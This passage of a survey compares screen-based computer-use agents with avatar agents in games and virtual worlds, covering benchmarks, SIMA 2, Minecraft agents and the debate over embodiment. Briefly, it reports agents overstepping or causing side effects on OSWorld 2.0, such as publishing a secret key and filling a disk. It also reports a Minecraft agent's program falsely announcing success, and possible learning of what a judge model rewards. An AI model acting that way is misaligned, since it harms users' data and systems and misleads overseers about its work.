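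A good score also does not prove that the agent used the graphical interface. According to Epoch AI, about 15% of the tasks in the older OSWorld need only typed commands, and agents can rely heavily on scripts for another 30%. Yuan and colleagues designed OSWorld 2.0 around graphical interfaces, but GPT-5.5 still devoted 78% of its effort to code, APIs and files, and Claude Opus 4.7 devoted about 37%. Some developers also give their agents extra tools. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes an agent that could run typed commands on OSWorld 2.0, while most of the official comparison agents had only the screen. In that evaluation, the same Qwen model acted as the agent, the simulated user and the judge of open-ended results.

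OSWorld 2.0 reports side effects separately from the score, so an agent can pass every checkpoint and still do damage. One agent uploaded a software project as requested but published a secret access key with it. Another saw that the computer had 398 MB free, downloaded 372 MB of audio and filled the disk. Newer models seem more careful. In OpenAI's own test, which used tasks chosen to provoke such behaviour, GPT-6 Astra caused harm or overstepped in 2.4% of cases, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1.

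## What changes when an agent has an avatar in a virtual world

Ordinary software is an easy environment for agents compared with most others, although computer-use agents still fail many long office tasks. In *The user interface as an agent environment* (2000), St. Amant and Zettlemoyer argued that software suited the planning programs of their day, which worked out a sequence of actions in advance and needed an environment that was discrete, accessible, static and deterministic. Interface designers were already building software with these properties because they also make programs easier for people to use. A virtual world often lacks several of these properties, and an agent with an avatar also has a body to control.

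### Four properties of ordinary interfaces

The argument starts from a simple model of a program by the researcher Alan Dix:

I: P → E

P is the set of command sequences a user could enter, E is the set of possible effects, and I is the function that maps each sequence to its effect. A refined version separates the result R, such as a whole document, from the display D, such as the part shown on the screen.

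Discreteness means the user enters separate commands, such as key presses and clicks on particular objects. The screen image is also discrete, because borders set buttons and windows apart from their background. Freehand drawing is an exception, since the exact path of the pointer matters.

Accessibility here means that users can get the information they need for a decision, not that people with disabilities can use the program. In a fully accessible program, users could work out R from D alone, which St. Amant and Zettlemoyer thought possible only for something as simple as a desk calculator without a memory. A word processor shows only part of a long document, but its user can scroll to the rest, open a menu to see the settings, or find out what is on the clipboard by pasting it and then undoing the paste. An agent needs only a few such "observation strategies".

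A static program changes only when its user does something. St. Amant and Zettlemoyer named new-mail notifications, network connection changes, and collaborative software as exceptions. They considered such events rare in most programs and often safe to ignore.

In a deterministic program, the same command under the same conditions always has the same effect. Response time is the main thing that can vary, and an agent can handle this by waiting and checking repeatedly for a response.

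St. Amant and Zettlemoyer excluded games from their argument. Games may hide information on purpose, change the scene faster than a person can react, or leave the player to work out the goal. However, some games differ from work software in only some of these ways. St. Amant and Zettlemoyer had also built an agent that played Microsoft Solitaire, which hides some of the cards but stays still until the player moves one.

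### The prototype in Adobe Illustrator

St. Amant and Zettlemoyer built interface softbots, or "ibots". *User Interface Softbots* (2000) contrasts them with earlier interface agents, which needed an API or a program's source code. An ibot read the screen and used the mouse and keyboard, so it was a user-like bot by the three questions used earlier.

The ibot's image-processing software divided the screen into regions by looking for edges. It then described each region with 29 functions, such as one for its area, and applied 80 hand-written rules to identify it. One rule classified a down arrow as part of a drop-down box if the arrow was on a raised button to the right of a sunken text area that was wider than it was high. To act, the ibot put mouse and keyboard events into the operating system's queue, where they looked the same as a user's.

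In the main demonstration, the ibot had to put the words "The Ibot Report" at a certain place on a page in Adobe Illustrator, an unmodified commercial drawing program. It selected the text tool, moved to position (190, 100) and typed the words. It then opened the "Type" menu twice, once to set the size to 24 points and once to choose the font Braggadocio.

The user then changed the font and size by hand and asked for a box to the left of the text. The ibot examined the altered text on the screen and drew a box of a suitable size, which a recorded macro could not have done.

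The ibot relied heavily on the four properties. It divided its task into parts, planned each part separately, and reread the screen only when it started a new part or used a menu. This works as long as nothing else moves in the meantime. The prototype could read only one typeface, had trouble with scrolling and could not learn to recognise new kinds of objects. The user had to wait for it to finish before giving it another goal.

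St. Amant and Young (2001), in *Interface Agents in Model World Environments*, recommended graphical interfaces to other researchers as a good compromise. Their problems are realistic but solvable, and an agent's performance in them is fairly easy to measure.

### How well the properties hold on web pages

Most actions on web pages are still discrete. *WebOperator* (2025) describes a web agent whose basic actions are clicking an element, filling in a field, scrolling and choosing from a list. Online maps and drawing tools are exceptions, as drawing programs were in 2000.

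Most information is still accessible, but some disappears before an agent can read it. *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents 149 desktop tasks in which something important happens between two screenshots. In one, a "Cache Error" message with a "Refresh" button appears briefly, and an agent that misses it keeps clicking "Login" without success. Scrolling can't bring the message back, so Liu and colleagues gave their own agent selected frames from a continuous screen recording.

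The screen's tendency to stay still has weakened the most. According to Web Almanac's *Performance*, an analysis of millions of websites, 72% of desktop pages and 81% of mobile pages had good layout stability in July 2025. On the others, content moves more than it should, for instance because an image loads late and pushes the text down. A shift's score is the share of the screen it affects multiplied by how far the content moves, as a fraction of the screen's size. A shift that affects half the screen and moves content by a tenth of the screen's height scores 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, well within the limit of 0.1 for a "good" page. But on a phone screen 800 pixels high, that shift moves content 80 pixels, enough to put a different button under an agent's tap.

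A page's content can also change while its layout stays the same. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes prices that refresh and login codes that expire while an agent is deciding what to do, as well as an advert that covers part of the Forbes homepage shortly after it loads. Browsers have no standard way to freeze a page while the agent decides. Agents that name the element they want often cope with a shifted layout, but naming the "Buy" button correctly doesn't help if the price has gone up.

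Even so, most pages stay unchanged most of the time. *Region4Web* analysed recorded tasks on 137 real websites. Consecutive actions took place on the same page 78% of the time, and 52.9% of these same-page steps left the DOM unchanged. The analysis compares the page at one action with the page at the next, so it would miss a message that appeared and disappeared in between.

Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, measured what happens when an agent's environment changes before it acts. Their agent, which used the model Qwen3.8-27B, had to click a balloon. It always succeeded when the balloon stayed still. When the balloon drifted at 8 pixels per second, the agent clicked before the deadline but always missed, because it aimed at the balloon's position in its first screenshot.

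Looking again and starting over can make things worse, because it takes more time. These are some of the success rates, in per cent:

| What changes while the model works | Keep the original click | Start again with a new screenshot | Update only the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| The balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| The balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
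| The balloon jumps 96 pixels once and stays there | 0 | 99 | 100 |

Updating the position takes about a thousandth of a second, but the method needs code written for each task. It also can't help when the right action changes, as when a trading signal switches from "buy" to "sell". Few office tasks involve a drifting target. The single jump in the last row is closer to what happens when an advert loads late and shifts the page.

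Individual controls are mostly deterministic, and the remedy for uncertain timing has hardly changed since 2000. *WEBSERV* (2025), a system for training web agents, waits after each action until the page has had no unfinished network requests for a set period, such as half a second. If that never happens, the system reports an error after a time limit. Whole tasks are less predictable than single clicks because other people use the same website, so a search that finds a seat in the morning can find none in the afternoon.

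### How avatar agents perceive their world

Fung, Bachrach and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI Agents*, a survey from Meta, divide embodied agents into virtual avatars, wearable devices and robots. A wearable agent, such as one in smart glasses, sees and hears what its user does, and acts mainly by telling or showing the user what to do next. *Exploring Embodied Multimodal Large Models* (2025) also includes self-driving cars. Both surveys count an agent with a virtual body as embodied, and Fung and colleagues explicitly exclude web agents with no visual form.

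One of the two main ways an avatar agent observes its world is through a first-person image, which shows what the avatar would see from where it stands. *UrbanGround* (2026), a test that takes place in a simulated copy of a real city, draws this image from the avatar's position and direction after its last movement, so if the avatar stops facing a wall, the agent gets an image of the wall.

The other source is the world's engine, the program that runs the simulation and tracks the position of every object. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), an agent called Eko lives on a simulated island and receives a text list of every object's name, position, size, orientation, shape and colour, so it can find out what is behind it without turning around. Choosing between the two sources is like choosing between screenshots and the DOM, because engine data is precise and easy to process but includes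 things that a person in the same place could not see.

Luo, Tessler and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Active Perception and Dexterity of Simulated Humanoids from Visual Reinforcement Learning*, show how this choice affects behaviour. They trained a simulated human figure to find, pick up and carry objects in 512 computer-generated kitchens. Many earlier controllers received the exact position and shape of each object, so they had no reason to search. This one received small first-person images, typically 128 by 128 pixels, and data about its own body, such as the angles of its joints and the forces on its hands. Part of its reward depended on where it looked:

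r = 1 − √(1 − g · d)

Here g is the direction of the figure's gaze, d is the direction from its eyes to the object, and both have length 1. Their dot product, g · d, and the reward are both 1 when the figure looks straight at the object and 0 when it looks at a right angle to it. At 60 degrees, the dot product is 0.5 and the reward is about 0.29. When the object sometimes started out of view, the figure learned to look left and right for it. Nobody had programmed this search, although the reward for looking at the object clearly encouraged it.

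### Moving a body, by command or by joint

The same movement can be one action or hundreds, depending on how an agent controls its avatar. *SimWorld* (Ren, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated city in which an agent can give the command "sit on the nearest chair", and the software makes the avatar walk along a series of points and then sit down. The agent can also choose the smaller movements itself. The paper compares 13 simulators for avatars, robots and vehicles, including its own. Ten offer only small movements such as one step forward, one offers only high-level commands, and two offer both.

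*UrbanGround* has separate actions for moving, looking and jumping. A "look" action turns the agent's view sideways or up and down without moving the avatar, and the agent can also turn its view while walking. The agent therefore has to decide to look, whereas a screenshot shows the whole window at once.

At the most detailed level, the agent drives each joint, as Luo and colleagues' figure does. A click requires only the right position on the screen, but each of the figure's training attempts to pick up and move an object had several phases, each with its own reward. The figure earned rewards first for approaching the object, then for matching a suitable hand position once its hand was within 20 centimetres, then for carrying the object to a marker, and finally for letting go.

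Robots often combine these levels. Fung and colleagues write that an agent can specify where a robot's trunk, hands and feet should go, and controllers then calculate the forces in its joints. They suggest that a large learned model should send fewer than 20 commands per second and leave faster adjustments to the controllers. High-level commands save the agent a lot of work, but it can use only those the world's designers have provided.

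Avatars can also communicate with their bodies, which an agent that fills in a web form doesn't need to do. Fung and colleagues describe models that generate facial expressions and gestures from the speech of both people in a conversation. An avatar using such a model might spread its arms when it says "fly", or return a smile.

### The two settings side by side

The table compares an ordinary shopping website with a shared three-dimensional world. The last column lists cases that do not fit the contrast.

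| | Screen agent on a website | Avatar agent in a virtual world | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | The open page at its current scroll position | What lies in front of the avatar's eyes | Eko gets data about every object, wherever it stands |
| Space | A flat page, where any visible control is one click away | Three dimensions, where the avatar has to get within reach | Some worlds let avatars jump straight to a place |
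| Time | Little changes between actions | Events continue while the agent decides | In *UrbanGround*, time passes only while an action runs |
| Physics | None | Gravity, momentum and collisions | Minecraft has no realistic gravity or inertia |
| Reversibility | Many steps have an undo or back button, but payments and sent messages do not | The avatar can walk back, but it cannot recover the time or unsay a remark | Developers can reset a simulation |
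| What counts as an action | A click, key press or scroll | A step, turn, glance, gesture or grasp, or a command such as "sit down" | Drawing with a mouse is also a continuous movement |
| What other participants see | Only results, such as a sold seat | Where the avatar is, which way it faces and what it does | Some shared documents show each user's cursor |

Ren and colleagues call digital settings "relatively clean", with clear rules and feedback, and contrast them with noisy, unpredictable physical and social worlds. St. Amant and Zettlemoyer made a similar argument 25 years earlier. In SimWorld, avatars can slide down slopes or trip over steps, and they share the streets with traffic and pedestrians.

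But the developers of a virtual world decide how difficult it is. *UrbanGround* stops the clock while the model is working, so a slow model isn't at a disadvantage. *Minimal Local Simulation Foundations for LLM- and VLM-Driven Agents* (2026) does the same in a simulated space-station module, where an agent has to find a logo on the wall. Both worlds are static in St. Amant and Zettlemoyer's sense, unlike a web page with a live auction. Giving an agent an avatar therefore doesn't by itself make its environment dynamic or unpredictable.

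### A difference of degree or of kind

What either agent observes depends on two things:

o = V(w, b)

In this formula, w is the state of the page or world, b describes the observer's situation, and V produces the image. For an avatar agent, b includes the avatar's position, head direction and posture. If the avatar crouches, a key under a table may come into view although nothing in the room has changed. For a screen agent, b consists of the open window, the scroll position, the pointer and the keyboard focus. The pointer and focus also affect what the agent sees, because hovering over an item may open a menu and the active field may have a coloured border.

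A user-like bot and an avatar agent both see only part of their environment and have to act to see more, the bot by scrolling and the avatar agent by walking or turning. The difference here is one of degree, as the avatar agent has far more to control. For an agent with a physical body, even changing the view can be difficult. *HuG* (2026), a project on humanoid robots, points out that such a robot carries its camera on its body, so it has to move its whole body and keep its balance to see from a new angle.

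A sharper difference is that the avatar is an object in the world it observes (in the formula, b is part of w). Walls stop the avatar, other participants can see it, and it may block a doorway. When the agent moves to get a better view, it also changes the situation for everyone else. A screen agent can scroll down to read a shop's terms and scroll back up without affecting the shop's stock or prices, but an avatar that leaves a queue to read a timetable may lose its place.

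This is closer to a difference of kind, although there are cases in between. For example, a page may load more products when a visitor scrolls, and a cursor in a shared document shows colleagues where someone is working. An agent can also have a body without having a bodily viewpoint. Eko can carry, stack and throw objects, so its body affects what it can do, but its observations would list the same objects wherever it stood.

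### Buying a train ticket both ways

Suppose a user wants a single ticket from Leeds to York on the first train after 14:00, for no more than £20. The steps, prices and distances below are invented for illustration. On a website, the errand might go like this:

| Step | Observation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A form with empty "From" and "To" fields | Type "Leeds" in the first field |
| 2 | "Leeds" in the first field | Type "York" in the second |
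| 3 | A drop-down list of times | Choose 14:00 |
| 4 | A completed form | Click "Search" |
| 5 | A list of trains, with the prices below the edge of the window | Scroll down |
| 6 | The 14:05 train for £16 | Click "Select" |
| 7 | A saved bank card and a total of £16 | Click "Pay" |
| 8 | A confirmation page | Check the route, time and price, then stop |

In a virtual station with a ticket counter, the agent has the same goal but different problems:

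| Step | Observation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An entrance hall, with a pillar in front of the departure board | Step to the left |
| 2 | The board, which lists a train to York at 14:05 | Turn to look for the counter |
| 3 | The counter 20 metres away, with two people waiting | Walk to the end of the queue |
| 4 | The back of the person in front | Wait, and move up when there is space |
| 5 | The clerk, now close enough to hear | Face the clerk and ask for a single to York on the 14:05 |
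| 6 | The clerk's reply that it costs £16 | Agree and hand over the money |
| 7 | A ticket on the counter | Reach out and pick it up |
| 8 | The ticket in the avatar's hand | Read the route, time and price, then stop |

Both versions have eight steps only because the second table uses high-level actions. If the avatar moves half a metre per action, the 20-metre walk alone takes 40 actions. If the agent sets the joints 30 times a second, a 15-second walk takes 450 actions. The website's count also depends on how actions are defined, since typing "Leeds" key by key takes five actions instead of one. Comparing step counts between the two settings therefore makes little sense unless the actions are of similar size.

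In both settings, the situation limits what the agent can do next. *WebOperator* lets its agent choose from a list only when the page contains one, and go back only when there is an earlier page. In the station, the limits come from distance, so the agent can't talk to the clerk from the entrance or pick up the ticket until the avatar's hand reaches it.

The two agents would also fail in different ways. If the price rises to £22 after step 6 on the website, the agent has to notice the new total before it clicks "Pay", because the back button won't undo the payment. In the station, the 14:05 may leave before the avatar reaches the counter if the queue is slow, and someone may step into the gap if the agent takes too long to move up.

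The station might also have a ticket machine. An avatar would have to walk to it and stand where the screen is legible, but after that the task is much like the one on the website. The agent could also do everything in the station by watching the game's window and pressing keys, which would make it both a user-like bot and an avatar agent.

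## Agents that steer an avatar with keyboard and mouse

Researchers have built agents, mainly for video games, that are both user-like bots and avatar agents. An agent can be both because none of the three questions for recognising a user-like bot concerns what its key presses control, which may be a form or a character's movement. These agents are a good test of the distinction, since the contrast that Gidey and colleagues draw between the two makes it easy to assume that every agent is one or the other.

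### Two ways to control a Minecraft character

Minecraft is a game about gathering materials and crafting tools in a world made of blocks. OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) presented an agent that learned to play it from online videos. These videos don't show which keys the player pressed, so the researchers first had to recover the actions. They recorded the screens, keys and mouse movements of paid players and used these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers an action from the images before and after it. This model then labelled thousands of hours of YouTube videos, and the agent learned to predict the labelled actions.

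The two models solve different problems:

- inverse dynamics model: P(a_t | o_1, …, o_T)
- agent: P(a_t | o_1, …, o_t)

Here o_t is the image at step t, a_t is the action and T is the last step of the clip. If later images show a tree getting closer, the player was probably holding the forward key. The agent's task is harder because it has to choose its action without seeing those later images.

VPT's agent plays Minecraft at 20 frames per second. After learning from videos alone, it could craft planks and a crafting table, which takes a skilled player a median of 50 seconds, or about 970 consecutive actions. With further training, it crafted diamond tools (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, 2026). To craft anything, it has to open a menu and drag items into slots with the cursor, so part of its play is ordinary use of a graphical interface.

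*Voyager* (2023) presented an agent that controls the same kind of character by writing code. It uses Mineflayer, an open-source JavaScript library for Minecraft bots. A language model writes a program for each task, and the agent saves the programs that work in a library of skills. Another part of the system chooses the next task. Voyager and similar code-writing agents also progressed as far as making diamond tools.

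To get iron ore, VPT's agent has to notice the ore in the screen image, turn until the crosshair is on it and hold down the mouse button until the block breaks. Voyager's program can query Mineflayer for iron ore within 32 blocks and have the character dig it up. The character does much the same thing in both cases, but only VPT's agent is user-like, because Voyager gets its information as game data and acts through a programming interface.

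### Beating Minecraft without looking at it

Agents that write code have since got much further in the game. In October 2026, Faldor and colleagues reported that four agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon model had defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. The agents started in a random world with no instructions on strategy. They took 27 hours and 14 minutes, wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times.

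At one point the team had to find an underground stronghold. The game's Eye of Ender is an item that flies towards the nearest stronghold when a player throws it. One agent threw two Eyes from different places, recorded their positions every 50 milliseconds and calculated where the two lines of flight crossed. That point was 43 metres from the right room, which was more than a kilometre from the team's village.

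Mineflayer also gave the agents information that no player can see, such as which blocks lay behind solid rock and the dragon's current phase of behaviour. A plugin planned their routes. Faldor and colleagues write that playing from pixels with a keyboard and mouse remains much harder, so their result doesn't show how well the same model would play that way. The result also comes from a single run on the Easy setting.

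Writing code causes its own errors, and 22% of the programs ended in one. One agent's program falsely announced a success in the team's chat, and the agent retracted the claim two minutes later. Each character had a program running only about 40% of the time, because the agent spent the rest reading results, thinking and writing the next program.

### SIMA and SIMA 2

Google DeepMind (2024) introduced SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent), which plays through the screen and was designed to follow written instructions in many games rather than get high scores in one. According to *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of its successor, SIMA learned more than 600 skills, such as "climb the ladder" and "open the map". It could follow only short, direct instructions and couldn't answer in words.

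*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), the technical report on the new version, describes an agent that receives 720p video of the game but none of the game's internal data. The agent produces text, which software converts into presses of any of 96 keys, mouse clicks and small mouse movements. It can also talk to the user and reason in words before it acts.

SIMA 2 started as Gemini Flash-Lite, a small and fast language model, and its training had three parts:

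1. The model learned from recordings of people playing, mixed with ordinary text and image data so that it would keep its general abilities. Some people played freely and described their actions afterwards. Others worked in pairs, in which one gave instructions and the other played, so that the instruction always came before the action.
2. A larger Gemini model added reasoning and dialogue to a small number of good recordings. People rarely explain themselves while they play, so the original recordings had little of either.
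3. The agent practised tasks whose outcome a program could check, and received rewards for success.

SIMA 2 trained in three research environments and in games including No Man's Sky, Valheim, Satisfactory and Goat Simulator 3. On test tasks in these worlds, it succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 31% for the first SIMA and 71% for people, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind’s SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act* (2025).

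The six-point gap makes SIMA 2 look closer to a good player than it is. Most of the tasks are short, such as picking berries or opening an inventory, and some have a three-second time limit. The people tested had played the games before but often ran out of time. SIMA 2 did worst in areas such as combat. To hunt a deer in Valheim, for example, a player usually has to crouch, approach from downwind and strike quickly. If the deer escapes, the player has to chase it and make split-second decisions.

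Training on language and images alone does not teach a general model these skills. Without the game training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded in 3.2% of the automatically checked tasks and the larger Gemini Pro in 7.0%. The game training that produced SIMA 2 also lowered the original model's scores by 8% on a coding test, 15% on a mathematics test and 20% on a science test. The drop in science is large for an agent that is supposed to reason about unfamiliar situations, although the SIMA Team calls these losses modest.

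### How SIMA 2 does in unseen worlds

The SIMA Team kept some games out of the training, including ASKA, a Viking survival game, and a research version of Minecraft with 50 tasks. The first SIMA managed only two of the Minecraft tasks, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. SIMA 2 managed 26, but it tried each task from 15 different starting points and may have failed many of those attempts, so its success rate isn't necessarily 52%.

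People new to these games also did badly, succeeding on their first attempts in about 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks. The SIMA Team concludes that SIMA 2's first attempts are approaching those of a human beginner. However, people learned the basics within two or three tasks, so the comparison covers only the first few minutes of play. When they failed, people more often ran out of time, while the agent explored poorly.

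SIMA 2 also played the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk, a story-driven game, with a person giving it instructions. The game requires a suction tool that none of the training games had. The agent worked out from the words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" on the screen that it had to hold down the left mouse button. It used these words as signifiers, like the label on a web page's "Save" button.

In another test, SIMA 2 walked to named places in photorealistic worlds from Genie 3, a model that generates interactive scenes from a description. In *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, called playing in real time from visual input alone "hard mode". He was open-minded about SIMA 2's use for robots but said the real world is both harder and easier than video games.

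SIMA 2 can also practise without human recordings. One Gemini model sets a task, SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, where 50 counts as success. SIMA 2 then trains on the scored attempts. On a fixed set of ASKA tasks, it initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter and eventually passed all of them. The same model scored both the training attempts and the final result, so part of the gain may come from learning what that model rewards. A separate trial in which a person gave the instructions provides better evidence. After practising, the agent built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than the original SIMA 2.

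The version of SIMA described in *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, August 2026) was still SIMA 2. Google DeepMind has begun a research programme with the makers of EVE Online, a space game in which thousands of players share one economy. The work starts on an offline copy of the game, away from live players, and is meant to develop memory and planning over weeks or longer. SIMA 2 is weak at both because it keeps only a short history to respond quickly.

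### Learning from games and ordinary software

Spreadsheets and games both take keyboard and mouse input, so one model can learn from both. ByteDance's *Game-TARS* (2025) describes an agent whose three basic actions are moving the mouse by a certain distance, clicking a mouse button and pressing keys. Most computer-use agents instead specify the point to click. That doesn't work well in a first-person game, where moving the mouse turns the character's head and there may be no pointer to place.

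The same mouse movement can turn the view much further in one game than in another, so ByteDance's researchers multiplied the recorded mouse movements by random factors during training. The model then had to judge the right scale from the effects of its earlier movements. The researchers also swapped keys at random. If the instructions defined X as "move forward", the model had to press X, even though most games use W.

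Recordings of play have another problem, which is that more than 90% of actions repeat the previous one. A model could predict most of them correctly by assuming that nothing changes, and would then miss the moments that matter. The researchers gave each action a weight in training:

weight = (1/2)^(k − 1)

Here k is the number of consecutive steps so far with the same action. The first step of a walk forward has a weight of 1, and the fifth 1/16. A turn at the sixth step has a weight of 1 again.

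The training data for Game-TARS covered more than 500 games and over 20,000 hours of play. A later stage added recordings of agents that used ordinary desktop and web programs, wrote code or did research. The model achieved about twice the success rate of the previous best model on Minecraft tasks, and performed nearly as well as new human players in unfamiliar 3D browser games. With less than 10 billion tokens of training data, its low-level actions gave no advantage over the screen actions that other agents use, but with more data they performed better.

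These results show that a model trained on both kinds of software can play games well. All four main test environments were games or simulators, so the results don't establish that training on games made the model better at office work.

Menu tasks can also be harder for an agent than tasks in the game world. In ByteDance's Minecraft tests, VPT's agent succeeded in 6.0% of the tasks that involved acting in the world and 0.8% of those in menus. Both figures are low partly because the agent had learned to imitate players, not to follow instructions.

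### From desktop recordings to robots

Recordings of robots are expensive, so *D2E* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether recordings of computer use could replace some of them. Fourteen people recorded 335 hours of play in 31 games within a month. Fifty people at 13 institutions took a year to collect a robot data set of similar size.

Like OpenAI, the researchers trained an inverse dynamics model to label videos with actions, but theirs worked across many games. When the model predicted an action using only images up to that moment, the correlation between predicted and real horizontal mouse movements was 0.11. Adding images from just the next 100 milliseconds raised it to 0.80. The researchers used the model to label another 1,055 hours of YouTube videos.

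They then took a small vision and language model with a billion parameters, trained it on the game recordings and afterwards trained it for robot tasks. The baseline was the same model without the recordings. These are the success rates, in per cent:

| Robot test | No game recordings | 259 hours of human play | Human play and labelled videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, a simulated arm, all tasks | 84.8 | 96.6 | 92.2 |
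| LIBERO, long tasks only | 54.2 | 93.6 | 87.2 |
| Meta-World, a simulated arm | 19.9 | 25.0 | 24.8 |
| CANVAS, simulated navigation | 75.3 | 75.3 | 83.3 |
| A real arm that puts a cube in a box | 70.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |

The long LIBERO tasks account for more than four fifths of the overall gain on that test, so the recordings seem to have helped mostly with carrying out long sequences of actions. On the easiest Meta-World tasks, the models with game training did slightly worse than the baseline. The result for the real arm is weak evidence, because each model had 30 attempts and the difference was three more successes.

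Adding the labelled videos lowered the scores on LIBERO but accounted for the whole gain in navigation. Choi and colleagues suggest that handling objects requires precise human examples, while navigation depends more on planning.

Although "D2E" stands for "desktop to embodied AI", all of this training came from games. The researchers' software can also record office programs, but they chose games for their variety and to avoid private data. It is still unknown whether recordings of people filling in forms would help a robot. Because a robot arm has no keyboard or mouse, the model had to learn a different set of actions, but the game recordings gave it a better starting point.

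### Tasks that need a web page and a body

*Embodied Web Agents* (2025), a benchmark from the University of California, Los Angeles, connects simulated indoor and outdoor spaces with working websites to test agents on tasks that need both. These tasks include cooking from online recipes, shopping, and working out a location from what the agent can see around it.

An agent that reads and cooks well can still fail when it has to move between the web and the simulated kitchen. Suppose a recipe requires two eggs and the simulated fridge contains one. The agent has to remember the quantity after leaving the web page, notice that an egg is missing, and go back online to order more.

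Virtual reality (VR) apps place controls in a three-dimensional world. A button may float behind the user, or a drawer may open only when the user grasps and pulls its handle. Developers want software that finds and tries all these controls to check that they work. According to *Software Testing for Extended Reality Applications* (2025), such testing is much harder than on a flat screen because the interactions are finer and depend on complex spatial relationships.

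A click on a flat screen needs two numbers, while a hand controller in VR needs six, three for its position and three for its orientation. If each number can take 100 values, there are 10,000 possible clicks but a trillion ways to hold the controller, so random attempts with the controller often miss.

*Automated Testing of Prevalent 3D User Interactions in Virtual Reality Applications* (2026) presents XRintTest, a tool that maps the interactions in a scene and then performs them. It covered 93% of the 367 interactions in seven scenes and was about twelve times as effective as a random tester. The researchers left interactions designed for a single app to future work. One difficulty is deciding whether the result was correct, because a tester can pull an unfamiliar lever without knowing what should happen next.

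A language model might recognise such objects by sight, but labelling them was a weak point in a case study of this approach, *Harnessing Large Language Model for Virtual Reality Exploration Testing* (2025). Many other methods need access to an app's code or extra setup. Few of these methods work for most apps, because more than six major headset brands and more than five engines are in use. Agents that depend on a program's API have the same limitation.

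### Interface and body as separate questions

Whether an agent uses the interface made for people and whether it controls a body are separate questions, and all four combinations exist:

| | Controls a body | Controls no body |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses the interface made for people** | VPT's agent, SIMA, SIMA 2 and Game-TARS in a 3D game | A computer-use agent that fills in a web shop's address form |
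| **Uses data, code or other direct control** | Voyager, the Gemini 4 team in Minecraft, VR testers that depend on an app's code, and the robot arm trained with D2E | The Internet Softbot, or an agent that sends the new address straight to the shop's server |

Using a mouse and controlling an avatar each bring their own problems. SIMA 2 has trouble with precise mouse control, as many agents in ordinary software do. The Gemini 4 team did not use a mouse, but its characters could still burn, fall and drown. One drowned eight metres from a teammate while carrying all twelve Eyes of Ender. The teammate recovered the Eyes two and a half minutes before they would have vanished.

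An agent can also move from the right-hand column of the table to the left during a single task, as when it closes the recipe and walks to the fridge.

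## Whether a screen agent has a body and whether the web is mixed reality

So far, "body" has meant a robot or an avatar, so a screen agent, which works only through windows and web pages, has none. Some researchers use the word more widely and count such an agent as embodied. Gidey and colleagues also call the web a kind of mixed reality, a term more often used for displays that combine real and virtual objects. The argument about bodies is older and began with the practical question of whether AI researchers should build robots.

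### Brooks's case for robots

Early AI research dealt mostly with problems that programmers could write down in symbols. Alan Turing had recommended games and code-breaking in the 1940s because they need little contact with the outside world. Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, criticised this approach using a puzzle about a monkey that has to reach some bananas. The program receives a description that lists boxes, bananas and what is above what, so whoever chose what to describe had already done part of the thinking. The description suits the puzzle but would not help the program decide whether the bananas are rotten.

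Early robots worked in a similar way. Shakey, built at the research institute SRI in the late 1960s, sensed its surroundings, made a model of them and used the model to plan a route. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) describes such robots as painfully slow, even with the most powerful computers of their time and in specially prepared rooms.

Brooks instead proposed the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system's representations must be grounded in the physical world through sensors and motors. He wrote that "the world is its own best model", meaning that a robot connected this way needs no detailed model because it can look again.

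Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory at MIT, wandered around offices and collected empty soda cans from desks. One part of its software found a can and steered the robot until its arm faced the can, but sent no message to the arm. The arm began to move when it detected that the wheels had stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so Herbert would also take a can that a person handed to it.

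Brooks separates two properties that such robots have. A situated robot responds to what is around it at the moment, not to an abstract description. An embodied robot has a body and experiences the world directly, so its actions immediately affect what it senses. Brooks gives two reasons why embodiment matters:

- **Validation.** The designer of a simulation can assume that the sensors are realistic and that uncertainty in the robot's movements will not matter. The designer of a physical robot finds out.
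- **Meaning.** Without a connection to the physical world, a system can explain its symbols only by means of other symbols, like a dictionary in the hands of someone who speaks no language.

Brooks also argued from evolution. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and mammals about 250 million years ago, but writing is less than 5,000 years old. Brooks took this to mean that perceiving and moving in a changing world are the hard part of intelligence, and that language and reasoning are fairly simple once an animal can perceive and move.

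By these definitions, a screen agent is situated, since it reacts to the page in front of it, but not embodied. Brooks had no interest in "typed input and output", which are not physically grounded.

Brooks treated the hypothesis as empirical, and the evidence since then is mixed. Agents that have never had a body can now complete some office jobs that take a person an hour or more, which counts against the claim that intelligence requires physical grounding. A defender could reply that their models learned from text and pictures made by people with bodies, and so acquired the grounding indirectly. The argument from evolution has held up better, since models that could write good code in 2026 still failed to close an advertisement that moved around the screen.

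### Etzioni's reply

Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, accepted for the sake of argument that researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but argued that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Operating systems and databases are also real environments, so robots are not necessary. Using robots is also not enough, because a robot project can easily become a project about the mechanics of seeing and moving instead of what Etzioni considered the core problems of AI, such as planning with incomplete information.

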